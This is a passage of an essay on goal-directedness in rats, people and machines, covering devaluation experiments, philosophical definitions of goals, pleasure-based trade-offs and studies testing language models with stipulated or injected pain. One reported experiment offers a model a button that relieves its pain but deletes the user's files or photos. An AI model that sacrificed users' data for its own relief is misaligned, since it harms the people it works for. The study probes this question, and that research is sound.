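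The instrumental criterion is still useful. A rat might stay near a lever and paw at it simply because it associates the lever with food. Changing what the lever does can show whether the rat presses it because of what pressing produces.

Okasha would instead call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and apparently intelligent that no explanation without beliefs and desires is feasible. He admits that this is vaguer. It also means that an animal could lose the label when somebody thought of a new mechanism that could explain its behaviour, even though the behaviour had not changed.

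### Spoiling the food

Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the first successful experiment of this kind in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets, so that these rats rejected them. When they let the rats press the lever again, they gave them no pellets. The rats that had rejected the pellets pressed less than rats whose earned food had kept its value.

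An older theory holds that a reward simply strengthens the connection between a situation and the response that came before the reward. It predicts no immediate drop in pressing. Suppose the connection's strength runs from 0 to 1, each rewarded press closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, and the rat's presses per minute equal 20 times the strength. After 20 rewarded presses, the strength is about 0.88 and the rat presses about 18 times a minute. The illness happens away from the lever, so the strength stays at 0.88. A rat with spoiled pellets and a rat with good ones should therefore start the test at the same rate and slow down at the same pace as their presses go unrewarded.

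The experimenter has to rule out simpler reasons for the drop, since illness might make a rat sluggish or averse to the cage. One experiment addressed this with 32 rats, which pressed a lever for either food pellets or liquid sucrose, with a reward available every 30 seconds on average, and received the other food free. The researchers then paired illness with the earned food for half the rats and with the free food for the other half. If illness or disgust reduced activity in general, it should have affected both halves equally.

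Offering two actions at once is a stricter test, because sluggishness or a dislike of the cage cannot explain a preference between them. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sucrose. The rats then ate as much of one food as they wanted for an hour. When they could choose between the lever and the chain, with neither producing food, they favoured the action that had earned the other food. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson later found a similar effect with two levers whose foods differed in only one taste.

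### Rats with more practice

The effect depends on the amount of training. In 1980 Adams reported that devaluing the food after training did not change how much his rats pressed. In 1982 he compared rats given different amounts of training. When tested without food, rats whose food he had paired with a toxin pressed less if they had been trained only a little, but not if they had been trained extensively.

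McFarland's account fits the more practised rats well, because they pressed the lever even though they no longer wanted the food. But it does not fit the less practised rats, which were the same species and pressed the same kind of lever. So there may be no single answer to whether rats are goal-directed, even for one action.

Daw and colleagues explained this in 2005 by proposing that the brain chooses actions using either cached values or a model, whichever is less uncertain. The model makes better use of a few experiences, so it is less uncertain early in training, before the cached values have become accurate.

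In the earlier example of the animal at the fork, the correct value of going right is 9. The animal's cached value is 0 after the first trip and rises to 2.25, 4.5, 6.19, 7.31 and 8.02 over the next five. If its calculations from a model are typically wrong by 1, they are more accurate than the cached value after each of the first five trips and slightly less accurate after the sixth. The animal cannot observe these errors directly, so it would have to estimate how uncertain each method is.

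Extended practice doesn't always make rats insensitive to devaluation, so practice alone is a poor guide to what controls an action. Eric Garr and Andrew Delamater reported in 2019 that rats trained to perform a chain of different actions still responded to devaluation after 60 days. Few researchers have varied the amount of training on ratio schedules, where food depends on the number of responses, so it is unclear whether long training has the same effect there.

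### Doing without cognition

Spier and McFarland's 1998 conference paper, *Learning to do without Cognition*, took the sceptical side. McFarland uses "cognition" to mean the manipulation of explicit representations, so the challenge is to explain what rats learn without assuming that they have any. Spier used robots to study the same subject in *Robotic experiments on rat instrumental learning*, a chapter in a book that McFarland co-edited.

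The following design illustrates what a sceptic might try, though theirs may have differed. Suppose a simulated rat stores two sets of numbers. The first records how reliably each action has produced each food, e.g. 0.9 for pressing and pellets, and 0.9 for pulling the chain and sucrose. The second records the rat's appetite for each food, which starts at 1 and changes only when the rat eats that food or becomes ill after eating it. A fixed circuit sets the strength of each action by multiplying its reliability by the appetite for the food it produces.

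If the simulated rat becomes ill after eating pellets, its appetite for them falls to 0. The strength of pressing the lever then falls from 0.9 to 0 before the rat touches it again, while the strength of pulling the chain stays at 0.9. The rat therefore passes the devaluation test, including the version with two actions, without comparing plans or drawing an inference.

But this design still represents the outcome, just in a different place. An engineer could find the number that connects pressing with pellets and make it connect pressing with sucrose instead, and the simulated rat would then press when it had an appetite for sucrose. The number is physically identifiable and carries information about what pressing produces, and the circuit uses it. The design leaves out deliberation, but the number satisfies McFarland's definition of an explicit representation unless he insists that only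 a "someone" can be a user.

To explain the rat's behaviour without any representation of the outcome, a sceptic would have to find something in the cage during the test that could account for the difference between the two actions. For example, if the lever had picked up the smell of pellets and the chain the smell of sucrose, a rat that had come to dislike pellets might avoid the lever without remembering what pressing it used to do. An experimenter could prevent this by using a single lever that the rat pushes left for one food and right for the other. If the rat still avoided only the direction that had earned the food it now disliked, the difference would have to come from a memory specific to that food.

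A better defence of McFarland is that he did not count information that is simply part of a procedure as a goal representation, and a rat's knowledge of food is sometimes closely tied to one activity. In one experiment, rats learned an action that let them perform a second action, which produced a food pellet. The researchers paired the pellets with illness until the rats rejected them, then tested half the rats on each action. Neither action declined, although the rats visited the food cup less. If a single record of the food's value had guided everything the rats did, all three activities should have declined. The researchers suggested that the goal of the first action might have been the second action rather than the food.

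De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that simple associations can capture the everyday psychology of beliefs and desires. They distinguish two ways in which an association could work. In one, the thought of an outcome calls to mind the action that has produced it, so thinking of pellets prompts the rat to press. In the other, the rat first considers an action, which calls up the outcome, and then evaluates that outcome. They think the second is particularly important when an animal chooses according to its current needs, and their model includes both.

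When an association produces a rat's behaviour, whether the rat represents an outcome depends on what the association connects. An association between pressing the lever and pellets includes the food, while one between the lever and a movement does not.

### How a food acquires its value

A rat may represent a food and still be slow to realise that it no longer wants that food. In some experiments, researchers trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them after letting them eat freely. Although all the rats now had less need of food, only those that had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry pressed less. The others had not yet learned that the pellets were less attractive when they were not hungry.

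Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*. The rat seems to store a value for the pellets themselves, which it updates by eating them. It resembles both animals at the fork, because it knows which food an action leads to but relies on a stored estimate of how good that food is. Someone who orders the same rich dessert as last time may make a similar mistake, and realise only at the second mouthful that she is full.

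Incentive learning offers some support to McFarland. The rat relies on what happened when it last ate the food, rather than working out what would serve it best from its current need for calories. Its apparent foresight therefore depends on adjustments it has already made.

But rats can also respond to a need they have never had before. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a blog post, contrasts these results with an experiment by the neuroscientists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. Rats that had always been well nourished learned to avoid a cue that signalled an unpleasantly salty liquid. When the researchers made them short of salt, the rats immediately approached the cue. They had never tasted the liquid while they needed salt, so they could not have cached a high value for it.

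Such results matter because many researchers had assumed that an animal learns the value of a cue only by caching. Dayan and Berridge argue that this learning can be model-based too. The salt experiment also bears on Okasha's objection, because the rats could have been using a represented outcome without meeting the instrumental criterion. Their approach to the cue depended on the present value of what it signalled, but they did not have to learn that approaching would cause the salt to arrive.

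### Passing without planning, and failing with a plan

Passing a devaluation test does not show that an animal plans, because it could also pass by using a *successor representation*, which Dayan proposed in 1993. This stores, for each situation or action, how often the learner can expect to encounter each later situation, with more distant encounters counting for less. The learner stores the rewards of those situations separately and multiplies them by the expected encounters when it has to choose.

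At the fork, a learner of this kind would store 0.9 of a fruit for going right, because the fruit is one step away and the discount factor is 0.9. If the fruit is worth 10, going right is worth 9. If the fruit then loses its value, the value of going right immediately drops to 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the learner goes left for the seeds. It makes the same choice as the model-based animal without working through the route.

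An experimenter can distinguish them by changing the route instead of the fruit. Suppose she puts the animal down just past the fork, on the right-hand side, and lets it learn that a wall now blocks the way to the fruit. When a model-based animal returns to the fork, it can combine the fact that going right leads to the passage with the fact that the passage is blocked, so it turns left. An animal that uses a successor representation now has the correct values for the passage, but it still stores 0.9 of a fruit for going right at the fork, so it goes right and has to learn from its mistake.

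An animal that uses a successor representation represents an outcome, because it records the fruit separately from the fruit's value. So even if every rat that passed the devaluation test used this method, the result would count against an explanation in which nothing inside the rat stands for the food. It would be weaker evidence that the rat used a model of the world to find a route.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an animal that uses a model may continue to press after devaluation. Suppose a rat values a pellet at 10, illness reduces this to 3, and the effort of pressing subtracts 1. Pressing is still worthwhile if the rat has nothing better to do, but researchers who record only whether it presses would classify this decision as a habit. A rat may also keep pressing when full because it has not yet learned how little it wants the pellets in that state, so its model contains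 an outdated value.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that in experiments on people, researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits when they fail to make an outcome sufficiently unattractive. To guard against this, an experimenter needs to measure separately whether the outcome has lost its value, for example by offering it free and seeing whether anyone takes it.

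### Habits are hard to produce in people

Habits have mostly been harder to induce in people than in rats, for which a little overtraining is supposed to be enough. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed laboratory attempts to induce habits in people. They pointed out that many experiments had produced habits in healthy rats simply by overtraining them, but that there was no similar body of work on people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had earlier obtained promising results after extensive training, but several later attempts did not replicate them.

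People may keep outcomes in mind even after long practice, though they plainly do some things out of habit, such as driving towards work on a Saturday when they meant to go to the shops. Alternatively, the laboratory training may have been too brief, or the unfamiliar setting may have made participants attend to what they were doing.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* supports the idea that the setting matters. The researchers turned the training into a mobile phone game so that people could practise in their everyday lives. Longer training on the app did make people less sensitive to devaluation. However, the people who engaged most with the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and received more rewards.

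In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found that people who relied more on model-free learning were more likely to be goal-directed in the devaluation test, while model-based learning was associated with neither habits nor goal-directed action. This fits poorly with the usual view that equates habits with cached values. The result needs replication, but it is a reason not to infer how people learn from a single devaluation test.

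Other researchers have tried the instrumental criterion by changing what the action does, for instance by making the response prevent a reward it used to produce. A person acting out of habit should be slow to stop. But Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this test did not detect habits either. The absence of habits in these experiments could therefore reflect a weakness in the tests, the training, or both.

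*The status of human goal-directed actions after manipulations of the action-outcome contingency*, published in 2025, examined what happens when an action no longer controls its outcome. Participants first learned to perform different actions for different outcomes. In one experiment, the researchers then omitted the outcomes of the target actions. In the other, they kept presenting the outcomes regardless of what the participants did. They then devalued one of the outcomes and tested the participants without presenting any outcomes.

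In the overall analysis, participants responded less for the devalued outcome, and neither treatment significantly reduced this effect. Rescorla had found the same for omitted outcomes in rats in 1993. If participants had erased the connection between action and outcome when it stopped holding, the outcome's value should no longer have influenced their responses. The treatments may still have had some effect, since the lack of a significant reduction does not rule one out.

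These experiments suggest that people keep an old connection alongside what they have learned more recently. They also show why an action can meet one of Dickinson's two criteria but not the other. Someone's action may still depend on how much she wants an outcome, even though she has just seen the action repeatedly fail to produce it. This is like walking to a friend's old house because you want to see him, even though you have heard that he has moved.

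Such results are hard to reconcile with the view Okasha says McFarland held in 1989, that not even people are genuinely goal-directed. When the experimenters changed the value of an outcome, people's behaviour changed with it. McFarland could dismiss people's reports of why they acted as invented, but this evidence does not come from such reports.

### Looking inside the brain

Behaviour can show that a rat remembers a particular food, and studying the brain may help find where the rat stores that memory. One candidate is the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the side of the brain. In experiments with levers and chains, rats with damage to this region were worse at using the specific properties of a food to tell rewarded from unrewarded actions. The researchers concluded that the region links a food's sensory features to the emotional effects of eating it. This link would correspond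 to the simulated rat's stored appetite for each food.

In the experiment with 32 rats, half had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain above the eyes. The damage did not disrupt their response to devaluation, so rats do not seem to need this region to adjust this kind of action. The contrast with amygdala damage makes it less likely that damage anywhere in the brain would interfere with the task.

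Dopamine signals also change with the value of a food. In part of male rats' brains, a cue that predicted food triggered less dopamine after the rats had eaten their fill, even though they had not experienced the cue together with the less attractive food. A purely cached value for the cue should have stayed the same. But rats are often full, so they may have cached a separate value for that state, which the salt-deprived rats could not have done.

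The most suggestive recordings come from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. Some of its neurons, called *place cells*, are each active mainly when the animal is in a particular location. A researcher who knows the location each cell responds to can read the order in which the cells fire as a path. While a rat stands still, its place cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path elsewhere.

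In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded these sequences in rats that had to return repeatedly to a remembered location in an open arena. Before a rat set off, the sequences tended to run from its current position towards that location. They also predicted the path it was about to take, even when it had not travelled between that start and goal before. If the rat were only following a local rule, such as climbing a gradient, there would be no reason to expect activity that runs ahead to a place it has yet to reach.

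Sequences that predict a rat's path may not guide the rat along it, because another process could both choose the route and produce the sequence. Interfering with the activity is a better test. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the short bursts of hippocampal activity during which such sequences often occur. Their rats became worse at a maze task in which the correct turn depended on remembering where they had just been. The bursts therefore contribute to performance, but interrupting them blocks any sequence they contain, so it is unclear whether sequences representing paths to the goal were responsible.

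Alyssa Carey and colleagues came closer to a devaluation test in a 2019 study. Their rats ran in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. The rats were short of food on some days and short of water on others. They generally chose what they lacked, but the hippocampal sequences were biased towards the other arm. If the sequences had represented the goal the rat was about to pursue, they should have been biased towards the arm with what it lacked.

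In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues likewise found no link between the content of sequences before a choice and what the rat chose next. The sequences more often represented places where the rat had previously received rewards, or places it had not visited recently. This suggests that they may help preserve memories for later use. The finding also makes the earlier result from the open arena harder to generalise. Sequences towards a goal might guide a rat when it has to find a new route, but do something else when it chooses between familiar arms of a maze.

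In a 2023 experiment, Chongxi Lai and colleagues showed that rats can at least control this kind of activity. They connected the recordings to a virtual environment, so that a rat could move through it by activating the hippocampal pattern for another place. The rats learned to reach goals this way without having to walk there. The pattern was physically identifiable, carried information about a distant place, and determined where the rat went in the virtual world. But McFarland's definition also requires something that uses the information, and here that was the researchers' computer, which read the pattern and moved the scene. In an ordinary maze, some other part of the rat's brain would have to use the pattern, and the recordings do not show which part does so or how often.

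## When an inner state counts as a goal

Whether a pattern in a rat's hippocampus counts as a goal depends partly on what we mean by a goal, and we can't settle that by recording from the rat's brain. Nagel looked for certain features in a system's behaviour. McFarland required an identifiable item inside the system and something that uses it. Dennett asks only whether we can predict the system well by crediting it with goals. All three could say that a walker following a map has a goal, but they disagree about simpler systems and about animals that have learned from reward.

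### Judging a system by its behaviour

Nagel wanted a definition that would cover people, tadpoles and machines. According to Okasha, Nagel used *plasticity* for the ability to reach a goal by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence* for the ability to compensate for disturbances. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. If you drink a litre of water, your kidneys excrete more water, and if you sweat heavily, they excrete less.

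A marble in a bowl seems to have both properties, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the rim and comes back if you flick it. Nagel excluded it with a condition he called *orthogonality*, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the system's response must not follow inevitably from the disturbance. When a hen pecks at a grain, we can imagine another hen that always pecks two centimetres to the left of it. But a marble on the left side of a bowl can only roll back to the right.

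However, physical law also determines what the hen does, given her nerves and muscles. And in a different bowl, with a dent in its side, the marble could come to rest in the dent. It is therefore hard to state the condition so that it excludes the marble but keeps the hen.

A different problem arises when a salmon returns from the sea but the stream where it hatched has dried up. The salmon can't reach the stream or get feedback from it, yet it still seems to be trying to get home. Nagel could reply that it would have reached the stream if the stream had still existed. But salmon recognise their home water largely by smell, so this one might equally have swum up a ditch if somebody had poured the right water into it. Its hypothetical behaviour is therefore consistent with several goals, and we can't tell from the salmon's movements which is correct.

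Okasha adds that these criteria fit people badly. Some people hold a goal only briefly, and someone whose first attempt fails may change her goal instead of her method. We still say that she had the original goal, apparently because we assume that she had it in mind.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to allow for failure without requiring an inner picture of the goal. They treat a goal as a temporary attractor, a state towards which the interaction between an animal and its surroundings tends. The animal has to start an action in relation to the goal, adjust it when conditions change, and end it in a way that makes sense, such as by recognising success or giving up coherently. A salmon that searched around the dry mouth of its stream and then tried another river might therefore count as having a goal, but a marble would not. The account ties success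 and failure to the way a living system maintains itself, so a thermostat presumably doesn't qualify either, since it does nothing to keep itself going.

Another option is to accept two kinds of goal-directedness. A system is *implicitly* goal-directed if its behaviour converges on some outcome from a range of conditions, whether or not anything represents that outcome. It is *explicitly* goal-directed only if it represents the outcome. McFarland draws a similar distinction between goal-seeking and goal-directed systems, but his definition of goal-seeking refers to a system's design, whereas implicit goal-directedness depends only on its dynamics.

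The two kinds of goal can differ in the same animal. A trained hawk's flight may converge on a rabbit while the hawk, if it represents any goal, wants to please a falconer who has already gone home. Only an explicit goal can be impossible to achieve, because behaviour can't converge on a physically impossible state. An inventor can work for years on a perpetual motion machine only because she can represent one.

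### The case for looking inside

Mayr had already argued that a process is goal-directed if an evolved internal program, written mainly in the genes, guides it towards its endpoint. Nagel objected that we can't observe such a program, so our judgements about goals must be based on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we find out that it is. Similarly, people could recognise gold by its colour long before anyone knew what distinguishes its atoms.

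Okasha rejects the genetic program as at best a metaphor, because genes respond to their surroundings and don't simply issue instructions. But he thinks something like Mayr's view may be right. Perhaps each goal-directed process has an inner state that represents its endpoint, and we need to mention that state to explain how the process works. The charging robot's stored coordinates are a state of this kind.

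This is close to McFarland's requirement of a token with a user, but less demanding. Okasha accepts unconscious representations that belong to a part of the system, so he doesn't need McFarland's "someone". Looking inside the system also solves the problem of the dried-up stream. If the salmon's brain stores the smell of its home water and uses it to steer, that record exists whether or not the stream does.

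A drawback of this approach is that a tadpole's growth into a frog would count as goal-directed only if its genes represent the adult frog, which is a controversial claim. The traditional examples of goal-directedness include a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's growth and the production of immune cells. Okasha accepts that these may have nothing in common except that they look to us like what we would expect if somebody were aiming at the result.

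A system may also represent something other than the goal an observer has in mind. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues point out in *Mistakes in action* (2025) that markers for a goal, rather than the goal itself, start and stop goal-directed actions. Blood has to clot at a wound, but the platelets that help it clot respond to a short sequence of amino acids that reliably indicates a wound. Relying on markers makes mistakes possible. A thermostat responds to the temperature of its sensor, so a candle underneath it can turn off the heating in a cold room. Nothing in the thermostat distinguishes the temperature of the room from that of the sensor, although the householder will say the dial stands for the temperature of the room.

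### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act on them. For example, the piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing when a predator approaches its young. Okasha describes work by the ethologist Carolyn Ristau, who found that this display depends closely on the predator's position and movement. She argued that the plover wants to lead the predator away. Someone who takes the intentional stance will expect the bird to change its display if the predator stops following, and can test this. If such predictions keep succeeding, Dennett sees no further question about whether the plover *really* wants anything.

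The stance works only if the animal's behaviour fits a consistent set of goals. Okasha describes an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that has to get inside a sheep. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a grazing sheep may swallow it. Most of the ant's behaviour makes sense if it is trying to survive, but the climb does not. Dennett could reply that we should also take the stance towards the fluke, which makes the climb easy to predict.

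Okasha concedes that if wanting something differs from behaving in every way as if one wanted it, no behavioural experiment could detect the difference. That is a good reason not to spend much effort on perfect imitations of wanting, but the imitations in this debate are imperfect. The robot with the stored coordinates drives to an empty patch of floor when somebody moves its charger, and the lamp-follower does not. If we know what is inside each robot, we can tell where predictions based on its apparent goal will go wrong.

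### A thermostat, a value function and a map

A household thermostat meets Nagel's conditions fairly well. It brings the room to 20 degrees from a range of starting temperatures, and does so again after someone opens a window. It also meets some version of orthogonality, since an electrician could wire the switch backwards so that the heating came on when the room was warm.

McFarland's answer depends on the design. If the thermostat has a dial, the dial's position is a token of the desired temperature. The switch that compares this with the actual temperature is the token's user, provided a user need not be a person. A kettle that turns itself off has no dial. A metal strip inside it bends when it gets hot enough and breaks the circuit, so the switch-off temperature is part of how the kettle works. One can take the intentional stance towards both devices, but saying that the kettle wants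 its water to boil adds little if we already know about the strip.

The answers conflict more seriously over a value function. Suppose an animal has stored an accurate value for every place in its territory, and the values rise towards a tree full of ripe fruit. The animal reaches the tree from anywhere, and if a fallen trunk blocks its path, it moves to the best neighbouring place and continues towards higher values from there. The fruit is its goal by Nagel's criteria but not by McFarland's. The stored numbers are tokens that the animal uses, but each stands for an amount of future reward, not for the fruit.

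For Dennett, "it wants the fruit" predicts the animal's behaviour well until the fruit loses its value, when the animal in the earlier example makes five useless trips. We could save the description by saying that the animal believes the fruit is still good, but it would refuse the same fruit if we offered it elsewhere.

A map with a cross on it has no goal while it lies in a drawer, because nobody is using it. If a walker follows the map to a mountain hut that burned down last year, she is in the salmon's position, and Nagel will find it hard to explain how the hut can be her goal. McFarland can still call it her goal because the cross is on the map, and Dennett can because we can predict that she will take the path up the mountain.

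| System | Nagel | McFarland | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a dial | Has a goal | Has a goal if a switch can be a user | Has a goal, but saying so adds little |
| Animal climbing stored values to a fruit tree | The fruit is its goal | The fruit is not its goal | It wants the fruit, but this predicts badly once the fruit is spoiled |
| Walker heading for a hut that burned down | Hard to say that the hut is her goal | The hut is her goal | She wants to reach the hut |

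The value function matters most for McFarland's argument, because reward learning could produce it in many animals. His answer seems better than Nagel's here, because it lets us predict that the animal will keep visiting the spoiled fruit, whereas an observer using Nagel's criteria would find this out only by watching. We usually don't know what is inside an animal, and in those cases Dennett's approach is still useful.

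### Automatons and pleasure

These answers leave open whether reaching a goal matters to the system that has it. In his 2008 book, McFarland approached that question through the quantity that an animal's behaviour maximises. On what he called the *hedonic* view, an animal facing competing demands combines the pleasures and displeasures it feels and adjusts its behaviour to get the best total. On the *automaton* view, the animal reaches a compromise between those demands automatically. He said the fundamental difference is whether the quantity maximised is explicit, as on the hedonic view, or implicit.

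But a quantity can be explicit without being a feeling. The animal that climbs stored values has a number for every place in its territory, so it maximises an explicit quantity, but those numbers are no reason to think it enjoys anything. Evidence that a brain contains an explicit value signal would therefore count against the automaton view as McFarland stated it, without establishing the hedonic view.

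The physiologist Cabanac (1992), who had people trade comfort against money, proposed that pleasure is the "common currency" in which animals and people compare their needs. He took the phrase from McFarland and Sibly, who had argued in 1975 that an animal must have some mechanism for weighing its different motives against each other at a point where they all converge. McFarland therefore did not object to the idea of a common currency, but he doubted that it had to be conscious.

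Cabanac (1986), in *Money versus pain*, describes an experiment in which ten men sat against a wall with no seat under them, a position that makes the thighs hurt. They reported pain after about 15 seconds on average, and their pain ratings then rose steadily. In five of the six sessions they earned between 0.2 and 7.8 French francs for every 20 seconds they held the position, and in the other they earned a lump sum. The time they held out increased linearly with the logarithm of the pay rate. Each rate was two and a half times the one below it, so each increase in pay added roughly the same amount of time, although the last increase was about 16 times as large as the first.

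The result fits the idea that people weigh pain against money, but it doesn't show that they use their feelings to do so. Another of Cabanac's experiments tested this more directly. Twelve people played a video game for an hour and rated their pleasure every five minutes. In a separate session they rated their discomfort while the room cooled from 25 to 7 degrees. Then they played the game in the cooling room and could leave whenever they liked.

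If they were maximising pleasure, they should have left when the discomfort of the cold cancelled out the pleasure of the game. Cabanac predicted this moment for each person from the earlier ratings, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.98. People typically stayed about five minutes longer than predicted. He suggested that they needed this time to make up their minds.

The prediction is impressive, although it comes from only 12 people. Heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature did not predict when people would leave, which counts against the crudest automaton explanation, that a certain skin temperature triggers an exit. But the brain might calculate the merits of staying without any feeling, then use the result both to decide when to leave and to produce a rating when an experimenter asks for one. The ratings would then predict the choice just as well without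 causing it, as a car's fuel gauge predicts when the car will stop.

People can also weigh taste against money. HealthDay's *Tasty Food is Preferred, But Only if it Costs Less* describes an experiment from Cabanac's department at Laval University in which people rated ten kinds of sandwich. When lunch was free, people chose the best-tasting ones first. When the researchers priced those highest, people no longer favoured them.

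Cabanac partly shared McFarland's doubt that these decisions have to be conscious. He wrote that a working man who takes a break adds up his pleasures and displeasures in a way that is "hardly conscious". On his view, the man feels tired and bored but doesn't notice himself adding up these feelings. Cabanac and McFarland therefore disagree about whether the feelings contribute to the decision, and an experiment in which ratings and choices always agree cannot settle that.

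### Trade-offs as evidence of sentience

The disagreement affects how we should treat animals. Many people think a creature's interests count morally if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. A rat left in the cold is suffering if the hedonic view is right about rats, but if the automaton view is right, its behaviour gives us no reason to think so. Whether the rat represents goals is a separate question. The robot with the stored coordinates represents a goal, and nobody worries that it suffers, while an animal could perhaps be in pain without aiming at anything.

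McFarland set a high standard for subjective experience: "The agent is the recipient of experience, and knows it." By this definition, a sleeper turning over to relieve an aching shoulder is not evidence of felt pain, and neither is a fish thrashing on a hook. McFarland concluded that we cannot yet tell whether animals feel anything. But moral concern does not seem to require that the agent "knows it". We try to comfort a baby with colic, even though it may not know that it is having an experience.

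Researchers often use a weaker standard that treats trade-offs as evidence, such as when an animal seems to weigh a reward against a risk of injury. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) report that such behaviour has helped change opinion about crabs and insects.

Cabanac described an experiment in which he and a colleague fed rats for only two hours a day for several weeks. Once a week the rats could also reach some especially tasty food, 16 metres from their shelter through a maze. On test days the maze was −15°C and windy, while ordinary food was freely available in the warm shelter. The rats repeatedly ran out to the tasty food, ate briefly and rushed back. They took up to half of that day's nutrients this way, and some got frostbite on their ears or tails. For less tasty food they went out only once or twice and stayed for less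 time.

The automaton objection is that a fairly simple circuit could do the same. It might send the rat out when the taste of the remembered food outweighs the remembered cold, and send it back when its ears get cold enough. With tastier food, its ears would have to get colder before it turned back. The circuit needs to compare the two signals, but neither has to feel like anything. As Brown and Birch note, critics make a similar point about *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons that can also make simple trade-offs.

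This objection is stronger against the worm than against the rat. People in Cabanac's experiments reported feelings while making trade-offs, and rats share a common ancestor with us and have a similar nervous system. The rat's trade-off adds to the case that rats have feelings too, because it shows that their response to cold is more than a reflex. The trade-off would be much weaker evidence if rats were not similar to people.

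### Language models and stipulated pain

Language models don't have that similarity. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested several of them with a simple game. They told each model to maximise its points, and said either that the best-scoring option would cause it pain or that a lower-scoring one would give it pleasure. The pain and pleasure were *stipulated*, meaning they existed only as statements in the prompt. According to Futurism's *Inflicting Pain*, the study was inspired by experiments that gave hermit crabs electric shocks of varying strength to see how much the crabs would put up with before leaving their shells.

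ZME Science reports that the study covered nine models and stated the intensity of pain or pleasure either in words such as "mild" or as a number from 0 to 10. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) gave up points in most responses once the stated pain or pleasure passed some threshold, in at least one version of the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure. GPT-4o gave up points for pleasure on both scales, but to avoid pain only when the intensity was a number. Llama 3.1 405B showed some graded sensitivity. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was, and tended to prefer points to pleasure however intense it was.

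A one-line program could pass this test by choosing the option with the most points if the stated pain is below 5 and the painless option otherwise. A language model is much more complicated, but it has learned from a great deal of human writing, in which people put up with mild pain for a reward and avoid severe pain, so it could reproduce the pattern without feeling anything. The rats were actually cold, and some got frostbite, whereas a model that accepts a pain of 8 loses nothing that we can identify. Jonathan Birch, who worked on both this study and the paper on animal trade-offs, said in Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* that with AI "there is no behavior, as such", because there is no animal.

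*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extended the experiment to trade-offs that do not use the words "pain" and "pleasure", since a model might rely on their everyday meaning or compare the two stated intensities. Only 8.3% of the combinations it tested showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 54.2% showed no detectable preference structure. This suggests that the earlier trade-offs depended heavily on wording, whereas a rat's reluctance to enter the cold should not.

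Other researchers have followed Okasha's advice and looked inside the model. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) examines whether a model's internal activity carries information about pain and pleasure, whether the model uses this information when it chooses, and whether researchers can change the choice by altering the information. If they can, the model has something like an explicit quantity in McFarland's sense. As with the stored values, this would not show whether the model feels anything, and the paper makes no claim about consciousness.

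Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to imitate pain and observe how the model responds. *The Pain Axis* (2026) claims in its subtitle that language models represent harm directed at themselves and act on it. Allchin, Allchin and Allchin repeated its experiment, in which a model chooses between two buttons, and titled their replication *Steering, not relief-seeking*. The title suggests a version of the automaton objection, that the altered activity may push the model directly towards a certain answer, just as turning a robot's wheel by hand changes its course without giving it a reason to turn.

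*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) used a design that separates some of these possibilities. One button relieves the model's pain, and the other flips a switch connected to nothing. In harsher versions, the first button also deletes all the user's files, or their poems and photos of their children. A model might press the first button in the mild version merely because it preferred the word "relieves" to "nothing", but if it also pressed that button in a harsher version, it would be giving up something it normally protects.

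After the model chose, the researchers asked it for a report. According to the paper's subtitle, language models do not report injected pain states. In Cabanac's cold-room experiment, people's reports closely matched what they did, which is the best reason to think that their feelings were involved. Without such reports, we would have much less reason to think that a model felt pain, even if it gave something up for relief.

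## Whether a training process has a goal

The language models in these experiments were trained by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, to lower a measure of error or raise a reward. Training is a form of hill-climbing, which raises the question of whether it has a goal. The answer may be different for the training process and the network it produces.

### Gradient descent

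The usual procedure is gradient descent. An engineer chooses a loss function L, which measures how badly the network performs with its present parameters θ (theta). The computer then repeats one update:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The arrow means "replace with". The gradient ∇L(θ) measures how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, and η (eta) is the step size. Each parameter therefore moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

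*The ground of optimization*, an essay on what makes something an optimisation process, gives the example of a program that calculates the square root of two by adjusting one parameter, θ. The loss is (θ² − 2)², which is zero when θ² is 2, and its slope is 4θ(θ² − 2). The table starts from θ = 1, as the essay does, but uses a larger step size of 0.05 to converge in fewer steps.

| Step | θ | Slope | Next θ |
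|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −2.688 | 1.334 |
| 3 | 1.334 | −1.171 | 1.393 |
| 4 | 1.393 | −0.333 | 1.410 |
| 5 | 1.410 | −0.074 | 1.413 |

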